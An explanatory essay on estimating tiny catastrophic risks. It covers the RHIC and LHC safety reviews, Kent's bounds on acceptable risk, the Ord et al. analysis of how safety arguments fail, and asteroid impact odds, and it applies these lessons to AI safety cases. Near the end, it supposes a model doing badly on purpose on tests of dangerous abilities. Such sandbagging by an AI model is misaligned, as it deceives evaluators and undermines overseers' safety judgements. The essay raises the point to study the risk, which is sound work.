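The laboratories could defend these arrangements on two grounds. First, only particle physicists could judge the physics, and about half of them used CERN for their research, so a panel with no ties to CERN would have been hard to find. Second, anyone could check the arguments, and some people did. In 2001, two groups of physicists, one including Giddings, showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has extra dimensions. Brookhaven's reviewers had dismissed that possibility for any collider in the foreseeable future.

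This is a good defence of the physics, but the reviewers also made claims about how much risk was acceptable, and they had no special expertise in that. Most of the mistakes Kent found in the Brookhaven studies were in the conclusions drawn from the studies' own numbers, so a risk analyst who knew nothing about strangelets could have found them too.

Some remarks by CERN's own staff also weaken the defence. In 2010, John Ellis, a member of the 2008 panel, told a magazine that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He may only have meant that the evidence from cosmic rays settles every new scare, and he added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its safety arguments. Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as "zero" instead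 of very small. Ellis replied "Absolutely" when a colleague praised him for never using the word "probability" in a talk.

### A bound that allows 120 deaths

Kent examined the numbers that the Brookhaven studies did publish. The main supernova bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years of collisions, sounds tiny. With the 6 billion people then alive, it allows this many expected deaths:

(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120

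The same multiplication for the other bounds gives a wide range:

| Evidence | Bound for ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars that burn up slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron, new collider's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

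Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But some of the physicists had said the bounds were reassuring by themselves. To test that claim, he asked whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk equaled the bound.

Alvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova study, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. For one person, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is trivial, about the same as an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent replied using two common principles of risk analysis, that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size, and that *N* people dying together is at least *N* times as bad as one death. By these principles, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. He thought it clear that the government would not have authorised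 a collider certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths.

He then calculated what limit would be consistent with existing safety policy. British guidelines on radioactive waste set a limit of one in a million per year for certain unlikely accidents, which would typically kill about five people. For an accident that kills everyone, the same number of expected deaths gives:

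(10⁻⁶ × 5) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

The supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher than Kent's limit. Kent also calculated a limit that included future generations. If the population stays at 10 billion and each person lives 100 years, a catastrophe now would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives over the Earth's remaining billion years, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. He acknowledged that including future generations was controversial.

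The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ depends heavily on the choice of radioactive waste as the comparison. That figure allows one expected death in 200,000 years, and almost every road would have to close under that standard. People accept roads partly because they use them, so roads are not a fair comparison with a collider either. Kent claimed only that calling the bounds adequate was inconsistent with "at least some established policy". The argument about 120 deaths is stronger because it needs no comparison with another industry.

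### How the mistake happened and how long it stayed online

In the first Brookhaven report, the committee wrote that the supernova bound was 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the rate at which the collider would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, so the committee had set the limit of safety at a level where the Earth would probably be destroyed.

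Kent later suggested how such careful physicists might have made this mistake. In the case with the smallest margin they called "comfortable", if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed and survived on the Moon. The chance that none did would be e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number would be one, and the chance of there being none would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe, but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

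The committee corrected its wording in 2000, but in April 2003 Brookhaven was still directing visitors to its website to the original report. Kent understood that the government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original arguments. He knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again or to tell the press about the changes. Scientists could find the correction in a journal, but most of the people reassured by the first version probably never heard of it.

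### Three in a million

An older story about a limit on the risk of destroying the world concerns physicists at Los Alamos, who considered during the Second World War whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Their report gave strong physical reasons why it could not. It mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work, but it did not estimate the risk.

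In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Kent could not see how any calculation had produced the figure, so in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that the wartime analysis was definitive and gave no basis for a probability. He suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent inferred that Compton regarded three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk.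 If so, Compton had no calculated probability to compare with that limit. Brookhaven later had calculations but had not set a threshold for judging them.

### Limits agreed in advance

Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable risk bounds before anyone proposes a particular experiment, studying well in advance whether the experiment can meet them, and involving "experts with no stake in the experiments". He did not expect complete agreement on a number, but he argued that without one, people may reasonably suspect that a safety review is public relations for a decision already made.

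One objection to such limits is that no experiment could meet them, and the Brookhaven evidence supports this objection for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The best lunar bound is 2,000 times higher than that limit. The committee's improved supernova bound, about 10⁻²² a year, is far below it, but assumes that iron can stand in for gold and that strangelets form at lower energies. If those assumptions fail, the bound goes back to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. A bound that accounts for this possibility meets the limit only if the chance that the assumptions fail is below 1 in 2 million, and nobody could justify that much confidence in them.

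Kent replied that more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments could almost certainly have greatly lowered the Brookhaven bounds. He also accepted that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and that a policy nobody could apply consistently would need to change. The objection seems right about 10⁻¹⁵, at least for evidence of this kind, but it doesn't justify abandoning limits altogether.

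*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper about safety cases for AI, explains that the severity of an existential catastrophe can look infinite, which makes even a negligible probability seem unacceptable. British safety regulation offers a more practical rule, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner of a risk must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For a collider, that might mean increasing the energy gradually and checking the results, as Plaga proposed for the LHC. The rule's weakness is that the owner may also judge what is practicable, so it still needs outside reviewers and preferably a maximum risk that applies regardless of cost.

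Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered an alternative "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent put that natural risk at about 10⁻⁹ a year, so the main supernova bound narrowly fails even this test. He also disliked the principle, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally. AI companies invite a similar objection when they measure only what their models add to existing risks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can grow without anyone noticing.

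Others objected that Kent had left out the benefits of the research. He agreed that benefits might justify a risk, but pointed out that the physicists had called the risk negligible, and benefits cannot make it so. Benefits are also hard to count for an experiment that mainly produces knowledge. The American judge Richard Posner attempted a cost-benefit analysis in 2004 and concluded that the Brookhaven collider was probably not worth the risk.

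Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that thresholds agreed in advance are still largely qualitative. A typical one is "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Without a number, a company and its critics can agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

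### What the courts did

Several people asked courts to stop the LHC, but by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether it was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under a treaty. A plaintiff in Germany sued to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation, lost, and appealed to the constitutional court. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

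Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho brought the best-known case in Hawaii. Wagner's letter to *Scientific American* had prompted Wilczek's comment about strangelets. They sued under an American law that requires environmental impact statements. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that US involvement in the LHC was too limited for that law to apply, but she wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists".

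A court with jurisdiction would still have had to choose between experts. An American case from 1946 shows that judges can act on a small chance of disaster. A railway company wanted to stop a coal mine from working under a mountainside that might slide onto its trains. Equal numbers of experts testified for each side. The appeals court accepted that the odds were against a disaster but sided with the railway, declaring that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also prohibit running the trains, since they too carry some risk to life.

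Johnson proposed that judges who cannot assess the science should examine the people and the institution behind it. In 2009, he suggested looking for weak theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias. In a later chapter, he concentrates on the organisation's culture, its internal politics, and what its experts stand to lose. He also suggests looking at how complicated the safety argument is, since every judgement call leaves room for bias, and comparing what experts say about their own field with what they say about others. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, warned that experts in finance have conflicts of interest but was content to rely on physicists about the LHC. She admitted that she did not quite know how to deal with the limitations of doing so.

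Judges don't need to understand black holes to learn from Johnson's method that expert reviewers can miss something basic. In 2007, one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. But almost everything on Johnson's list would count against CERN, even though its case for safety was very strong. Because his method can show that an assurance deserves less trust but not that a machine is dangerous, it seems a better basis for ordering an outside review than for shutting down an experiment.

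### When to look into a warning

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Price concluded that people who want to dismiss a warning about extinction have a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it.

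Price mainly criticized a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on present harms. Some leading AI researchers were giving the warnings, and Price thought the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with enough confidence. He compared this with the *Challenger* space shuttle in 1986. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. The engineers' own managers then overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board.

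Price also offered a rough limit of about 1 in 10 million for acceptable risk from AI, matching the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths, far more than the 120 that Kent considered unacceptable. Price called the figure very crude and did not say whether it applied to one model, one year or the whole technology. If he meant the risk per year, his limit is 100 million times higher than the one Kent based on radiation policy, even though both want more caution.

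Critics of the principle say it invites endless alarms, because anyone can get attention by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price answered that institutions should consider the expertise of whoever gives the warning. That helps, but it could exclude outsiders in a field where nearly all the experts work on the project the warning is about.

The collider dispute suggests that institutions can investigate even weakly supported warnings without much work. By 2009, critics had proposed five main ways the LHC could cause a disaster. One came almost entirely from a blogger who thought the collider's liquid helium might explode like a small supernova, and two CERN physicists answered him in a short paper. When Otto Rössler, a specialist in chaos theory, calculated that black holes might destroy the Earth within about five years, CERN asked an outside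 gravity expert to comment and published his objections. Even the long study of white dwarfs took two physicists only several months. Stopping the LHC would have cost far more than any of these replies, so it makes sense to require much stronger evidence to stop a project than to investigate a warning.

Price thought the objection hardly applied to AI anyway, because the probabilities that people were giving were far from tiny.

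## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

The collider physicists calculated the chance of a disaster assuming their reasoning was right, but did not estimate the chance that it was wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argued that when a calculated risk is very small, most of the real risk may come from the possibility of a mistake in the reasoning.

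Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so the two cases add up to the whole probability:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given that one. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes:

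P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). It can allow for a mistake in one part of its argument, for instance by proving the same step in two ways, but it cannot fully allow for a mistake in the whole, because that would take a further argument, which might also be wrong. Even if the argument rules out a disaster, so that P(X|A) is zero, the second half of the formula remains.

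### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives that a probability of 1 in 1,000 too. The formula gives:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Among a billion reports like this one, each about a different danger, about 999 million would be sound and the other million flawed. There would be one catastrophe among the dangers covered by the sound reports and a thousand among those covered by the flawed ones.

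A mistake in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. The formula is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not A), so doubt about the argument moves the estimate from the reported figure towards whatever one would believe without the argument. Doubt therefore tends to raise a reported figure of one in a billion, because nearly any alternative is higher, and to lower one very close to 100%. It makes little difference to figures in between. Ord and colleagues give the example of a correction that doubles a risk of 0.001% but only raises a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

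### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its inputs. Ord and colleagues thought this left out two kinds of failure, a false background theory and an arithmetic error, so they divided arguments into theory, model and calculation instead. For example, to estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, uses it and observations to model the asteroid's path, and then calculates the result.

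In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. His error was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. A geologist who left radioactivity out of the calculation today would be making a modelling mistake.

The model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They were leading experts in a hard science, and they knew that the stakes were high. They understood the relevant physics, but their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

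The paper's example of a calculation error is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. (The paper mistakenly calls it the Mars Climate "Observer", which doesn't affect the example.) Programming mistakes can stay hidden for years. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

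An argument is sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. A theory doesn't have to be exactly true to be adequate. Newton's laws are good enough for most asteroids but useless for electrons. If T, M and C stand for the three conditions, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

An argument's chance of failing depends mostly on its weakest part. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the argument has a 1.2% chance of failing, and perfect arithmetic would only reduce that to 1.1%. The formula assumes that calculation errors are unrelated to errors in the theory or model. This is doubtful when analysts hope for a particular answer, since people tend to stop checking once they get the result they expected.

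### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database, about 1 in 16,000 papers had been retracted. According to a statistical model, the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. To estimate how often people make arithmetic errors, they used studies of hospital drug charts, since hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful. About 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15–40% of those errors were wrong doses, so the dosing error rate was 1–2%. People who assess risks probably do better but are unlikely to be thousands of times better, so they suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

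These figures could be too low for a safety report, because a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas. The model flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and 24–36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might be substantive. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and found that 83% were real. The model caught only 60% of the errors they had planted as a test, so it probably missed many others.

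The figures may also be too high. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's security blog, responding to *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), objected that the collider papers had received far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. A flaw also may not affect a paper's conclusion. Bianchi and colleagues counted a mistake as substantive if it could seriously confuse a reader, and one of their examples is a data set described as 100 times its actual size.

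The best comparison is with earlier papers on collider safety, and their record is poor. Johnson argued in 2009 that because both main Brookhaven studies contained conceptual errors, people should take seriously the possibility of an undiscovered one in the study of white dwarfs. The safety argument about black holes had also changed repeatedly. After physicists found that the LHC might make black holes after all, CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that Hawking radiation would destroy them. A pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, and CERN then commissioned the work on white dwarfs. Even Kent's critique of the Brookhaven bounds needed a small correction, because an earlier version listed some of the bounds in the wrong order.

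But none of these corrections showed that a collider was dangerous. One of them added a factor that Busza and colleagues had left out of their lunar bounds, which made the case for safety ten times stronger. If "unsound" covers every mistake, P(not A) is close to one for a long report, but P(X|not A) is small because most mistakes don't matter. If it covers only mistakes that destroy the whole case for safety, P(not A) is much lower and P(X|not A) is far higher. Either definition works if it is used for both probabilities. Retractions fall between the two definitions, so the retraction rate gives only a rough idea of P(not A). Combining it with a value of P(X|not A) that assumes the whole case has collapsed would exaggerate the risk.

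Another objection is that scientists learn from their mistakes. In the 2010 essay *Advancing Certainty*, the pseudonymous writer komponisto argued that Kelvin's error is no reason to doubt today's physics, because physicists have found and corrected it. Komponisto added that anyone who thinks a calculation is wrong should have a better reason than "a vague sense of uneasiness". This is a fair objection to using Kelvin's error to dismiss any result one dislikes. But correcting known mistakes is little evidence of how many unknown ones remain, and experience does not always reduce the total. Bianchi and colleagues found that the average number of mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

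### Thirty steps and a thousand deaths

The supernova argument for the Brookhaven collider put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

That is more than a million times the bound. An error in one step might change the result by only a few per cent or make the collider look more dangerous than it is, so this figure is not the chance of a disaster. But it means nobody could be confident of the bound to anything like nine decimal places.

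For the LHC, they worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths. There were 6.5 billion people alive, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they chose only as an illustration, requires P(X) to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The part of the risk that comes from argument failure has to fit within that limit:

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Ord and colleagues generously assumed that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's would contain a serious error. For the risk to be acceptable, P(X|not A) then has to be below 0.15%, or below 0.0015% with the limit of ten deaths that Kent thought most people would accept. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a value below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question of safety, and that estimating these quantities would also need experts from outside physics.

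Johnson later used the same approach in his advice to courts. He suggested that the ceiling on the LHC's risk should reflect something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment was wrong. This sets P(X|not A) at one, as if every flawed safety argument led to disaster, though he acknowledged that a flaw would not mean the collider was dangerous. He also misread the 1 in 10 figure as the share of articles with flawed statistics in two leading journals, when Ord and colleagues had reported it as the share of individual statistical results that were flawed.

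### What to believe when an argument fails

The estimate now depends on P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues did not estimate. In 2009, a commenter on Schneier's blog illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical paper proving that a pink unicorn will not impale its author. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, the author does not have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being impaled, because a flaw in the proof would not put the author in any more danger.

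The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more general answer in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and one knows nothing else about the race. If the model has a bug, one is back at the prior, the probability one would have given without the model, which is about 50%. So even a small chance of a bug should reduce one's confidence a great deal. But someone who has misunderstood the rules of a lottery with a billion tickets still has no reason to think any ticket is more likely to win than another, so each ticket's chance remains one in a billion.

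The chance that an argument is wrong also limits how far it can lower the probability of disaster. According to Johnson, Mangano said in a lecture at Oxford that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. By Alexander's reasoning, someone who is 99% sure that such an argument is sound can lower their probability of disaster by a factor of about 100 at most, whether the probability calculated in the argument is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

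The size of the correction therefore depends on the prior. Here is the example of the one-in-a-billion report again, still with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In the last row, the correction disappears. Critics of the paper think this is the right row for colliders. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case for tiny priors in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), although he is writing about claims that humanity has a vast future. He argues that people can invent endless dramatic hypotheses that contradict each other, so most of them must have very low probabilities. Anyone who wants to give one of them 1%, or even 1 in 100,000, therefore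 has to provide evidence for it.

Ord and colleagues have only a partial answer to this. They ask for a substantive argument before anyone sets P(X|not A) below 0.15%, while Thorstad would ask for one before setting it any higher. For strangelets, at least, a figure below 0.15% isn't hard to justify. Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster and thought each unlikely. If the conditions were independent and each had a 1 in 10 chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Multiplying by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the other evidence fails gives 10⁻⁸, or 65 expected deaths. That is well within the limit of 1,000, but more than Kent's ten.

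A prior near one in a billion seems too low for strangelets, because physicists derived them from theories they already took seriously. That is more evidence than there is for an imaginary creature such as a unicorn.

Using the prior also assumes that the argument failed for a reason unrelated to the danger. At Castle Bravo, the reaction that the designers left out of their prediction made the explosion so large. Anyone who had learned beforehand that the prediction was wrong for that reason should have become much more worried than they were before seeing any prediction.

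### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that the uncertainty in every safety argument is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. They say that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

Rob Adams, another commenter on Schneier's blog, had a sharper version. He proposed the "pencilet", a state of matter that turns the whole universe into pencil if someone drops one fast enough. He gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that the physicists' objections to pencilets were wrong and a 1 in 10 chance that pencilets were real in that case. With six billion people alive, he put the expected deaths in the millions. (His own figures give 60,000.)

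The pencilet's mechanism works in only one direction, so the dangers no longer cancel automatically. But Adams had no grounds for his figure of 1 in 10. A theory invented for a joke deserves a probability so small that the expected deaths are practically zero. This is a better reply than inventing an opposite particle that destroys the universe unless people keep dropping pencils, because anyone could respond by inventing another particle.

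This reply deals with the pencil example but weakens the argument about the LHC. It requires people to judge that some disasters have a negligible prior, and Ord and colleagues had said of the LHC that "we really have very little idea" what value to use. If people can make that judgement for pencilets, physicists can at least attempt it for black holes. The paper's other reply, that the method could only go wrong if decision theory itself were flawed, is even weaker, because Adams used the method correctly and still got an absurd answer from an unreasonable input.

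The paper's authors do much better against the charge that their argument undermines itself, since it too could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should simply accept the reported one in a billion. The probability is then:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still a hundred times the reported figure. To get back to roughly one in a billion, a reader would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the correction is wrong. The reply answers doubts about the method, but not the objection of someone who accepts the method and thinks that P(X|not A) should have been one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000.

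### When two arguments fail together

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk of argument failure. Suppose each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

If they share a data set, a theory or an author, one failure makes the other more likely. Suppose the second argument fails in 30% of the cases in which the first one does. The chance that both fail is then:

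10⁻³ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁴

The chance that both arguments fail is then 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times higher than if their failures were independent. The second argument reduces the risk by a factor of about three instead of a thousand. Making the second argument more reliable in general would not help unless it also became more reliable in the cases where the first fails.

Ord and colleagues praised the study of LHC black holes for using several arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. They also recommended having other people repeat the calculations, using different theories and models to reach the same estimate independently, and checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. To counter bias, they proposed using two teams, an idea from the physicist Francesco Calogero. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a red team of devil's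 advocates tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds.

They wrote that such methods could often cut the probability of error by "several orders of magnitude", but gave no data. A recent experiment suggests that extra checking achieves much less when the checkers tend to miss the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. If their failures had been independent, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven of the 100. Using all 11 instead of the best one reduced the missed errors from 29 to seven, roughly a factor of four.

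Some of that overlap is unsurprising, because several reviewers were versions of the same model, and Litvak had made the errors harder to find after the first set proved too easy. But all seven were omissions. In one paper he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The Castle Bravo calculation also went wrong because it left something out, as did the argument from the Earth's survival before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it. A red team seems more likely to find such gaps than someone repeating the calculation, because its members start from the disaster and look for any way it could happen.

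### What this means for ratings of AI risk

The formula affects small and large estimates of AI risk very differently. Suppose that an argument about AI has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that without it a reader would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%:

| Probability in the assessment | After allowing for argument failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million ("negligible") | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 89.2% |

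The "negligible" risk rises a thousandfold, and almost all of the new figure comes from the reader's doubts about the argument. The 10% estimate barely changes. Someone who argues that catastrophe is nearly certain has to lower their estimate by the most percentage points, because a long argument for doom can contain a mistake as easily as a long argument for safety.

A company's report may cover one model for a few months, so its prior should be much lower than the chance that AI of any kind ever causes a catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over 78 years and, say, ten leading models a year, it comes to about 1 in 200,000 for each model. Multiplying by a 10% chance that the company's argument is unsound gives 1 in 2 million. The same calculation with the subject experts'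 median of 3% gives about 1 in 260,000. These figures are crude, since later models will probably be more dangerous than earlier ones and there are catastrophes short of extinction. Still, a company that used "negligible" to mean one in a billion would need either a much lower prior or extraordinary confidence in its argument.

AI safety arguments can also fail in the way the Castle Bravo prediction did. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If the model did badly on purpose, the argument is unsound for a reason that is itself a sign of danger, so P(X|not A) would be well above the prior. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model could deliberately fail those too.

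Companies rarely say how confident they are in their safety arguments. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) usually makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The paper proposes stating confidence in that claim as a probability, which would also show developers which doubts matter most. It applies this approach to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

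Such a figure would give readers P(A), but they would still need P(X|not A), which a developer can lower. If strangelets had been real, the physicists at Brookhaven could not have made them less dangerous, but an AI company can restrict what its model has access to and monitor what it does. A mistake about the model's abilities is then less likely to end in disaster. If these safeguards stop nine out of ten disasters that such a mistake would otherwise cause, they reduce that part of the risk as much as making the mistake ten times rarer would.

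## Asteroid warnings as a working system for publishing small probabilities

Astronomers routinely publish the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and they usually learn within weeks whether they can rule out an impact. Their estimates have a big advantage over most safety arguments, because astronomers understand the laws that govern an asteroid's motion extremely well. Almost all their uncertainty is about where the asteroid is and how fast it is moving, and new observations reduce it. Their hardest test in 20 years came in early 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 reached 3.1%.

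### How astronomers calculate the odds

Astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the background stars on as many nights as they can, then look for orbits that fit the measurements. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. A computer follows these orbits forward to the date of a close approach, which gives a range of possible positions for the asteroid. The impact probability is the share of the orbits that hit the Earth (Popular Science, *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?*).

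The region is usually long and thin, because a tiny error in the asteroid's speed puts it far ahead or far behind after several years. It can therefore be treated as a line. Suppose the line is a million kilometres long, every position on it is equally likely, and the Earth, which is 12,742 kilometres wide, lies somewhere along it. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres, and the Earth is still on it. The chance of an impact has gone up:

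12,742 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%

12,742 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 3.2%

The asteroid's path has not changed, but the Earth now takes up more of the line. If the line shrinks to 100,000 kilometres and still includes the Earth, the chance is nearly 13%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance is zero.

In real calculations, positions near the middle of the region are more likely than those near the ends, so the result depends on where in the region the Earth lies. The Earth's gravity also makes it a bigger target, because it pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), this asteroid would have approached at 13 kilometres a second and hit at 17. The target is wider than the Earth by the ratio of those speeds, which makes it about 16,700 kilometres across.

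### Why the odds often rise before they fall

Shortening the line from 1,000,000 to 400,000 kilometres removes 60% of the possible positions, so there is about a 40% chance that the Earth will still be on it. The average of the two outcomes is the figure the astronomers started with:

(0.4 × 3.2%) + (0.6 × 0%) ≈ 1.3%

A calibrated forecaster's current probability should equal the average of what they expect it to be later. If astronomers expected next week's impact probability to be higher on average, they would already have a reason to raise this week's. They know that the figure will most likely fall to nearly zero, but the small chance of a large rise keeps the average they expect equal to the current figure.

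The European Space Agency (ESA) told the public in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) that an asteroid's impact probability "often rises at first before rapidly dropping to zero". This is a fair description of the asteroids that make the news, since one whose probability falls immediately never does. But the usual drop is no reason to treat a 3% chance of impact as less than 3%, because that figure already accounts for the 97% chance that it will end at zero.

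### The alarms of 1998 and 2004

In March 1998, Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's announcement service, reported that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that a collision could not be ruled out. He published the warning without a probability and before a second team had checked it, and it made news around the world. A day later, astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, which showed that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres. Analysts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also found that the original observations had been enough to show that an impact was practically impossible.

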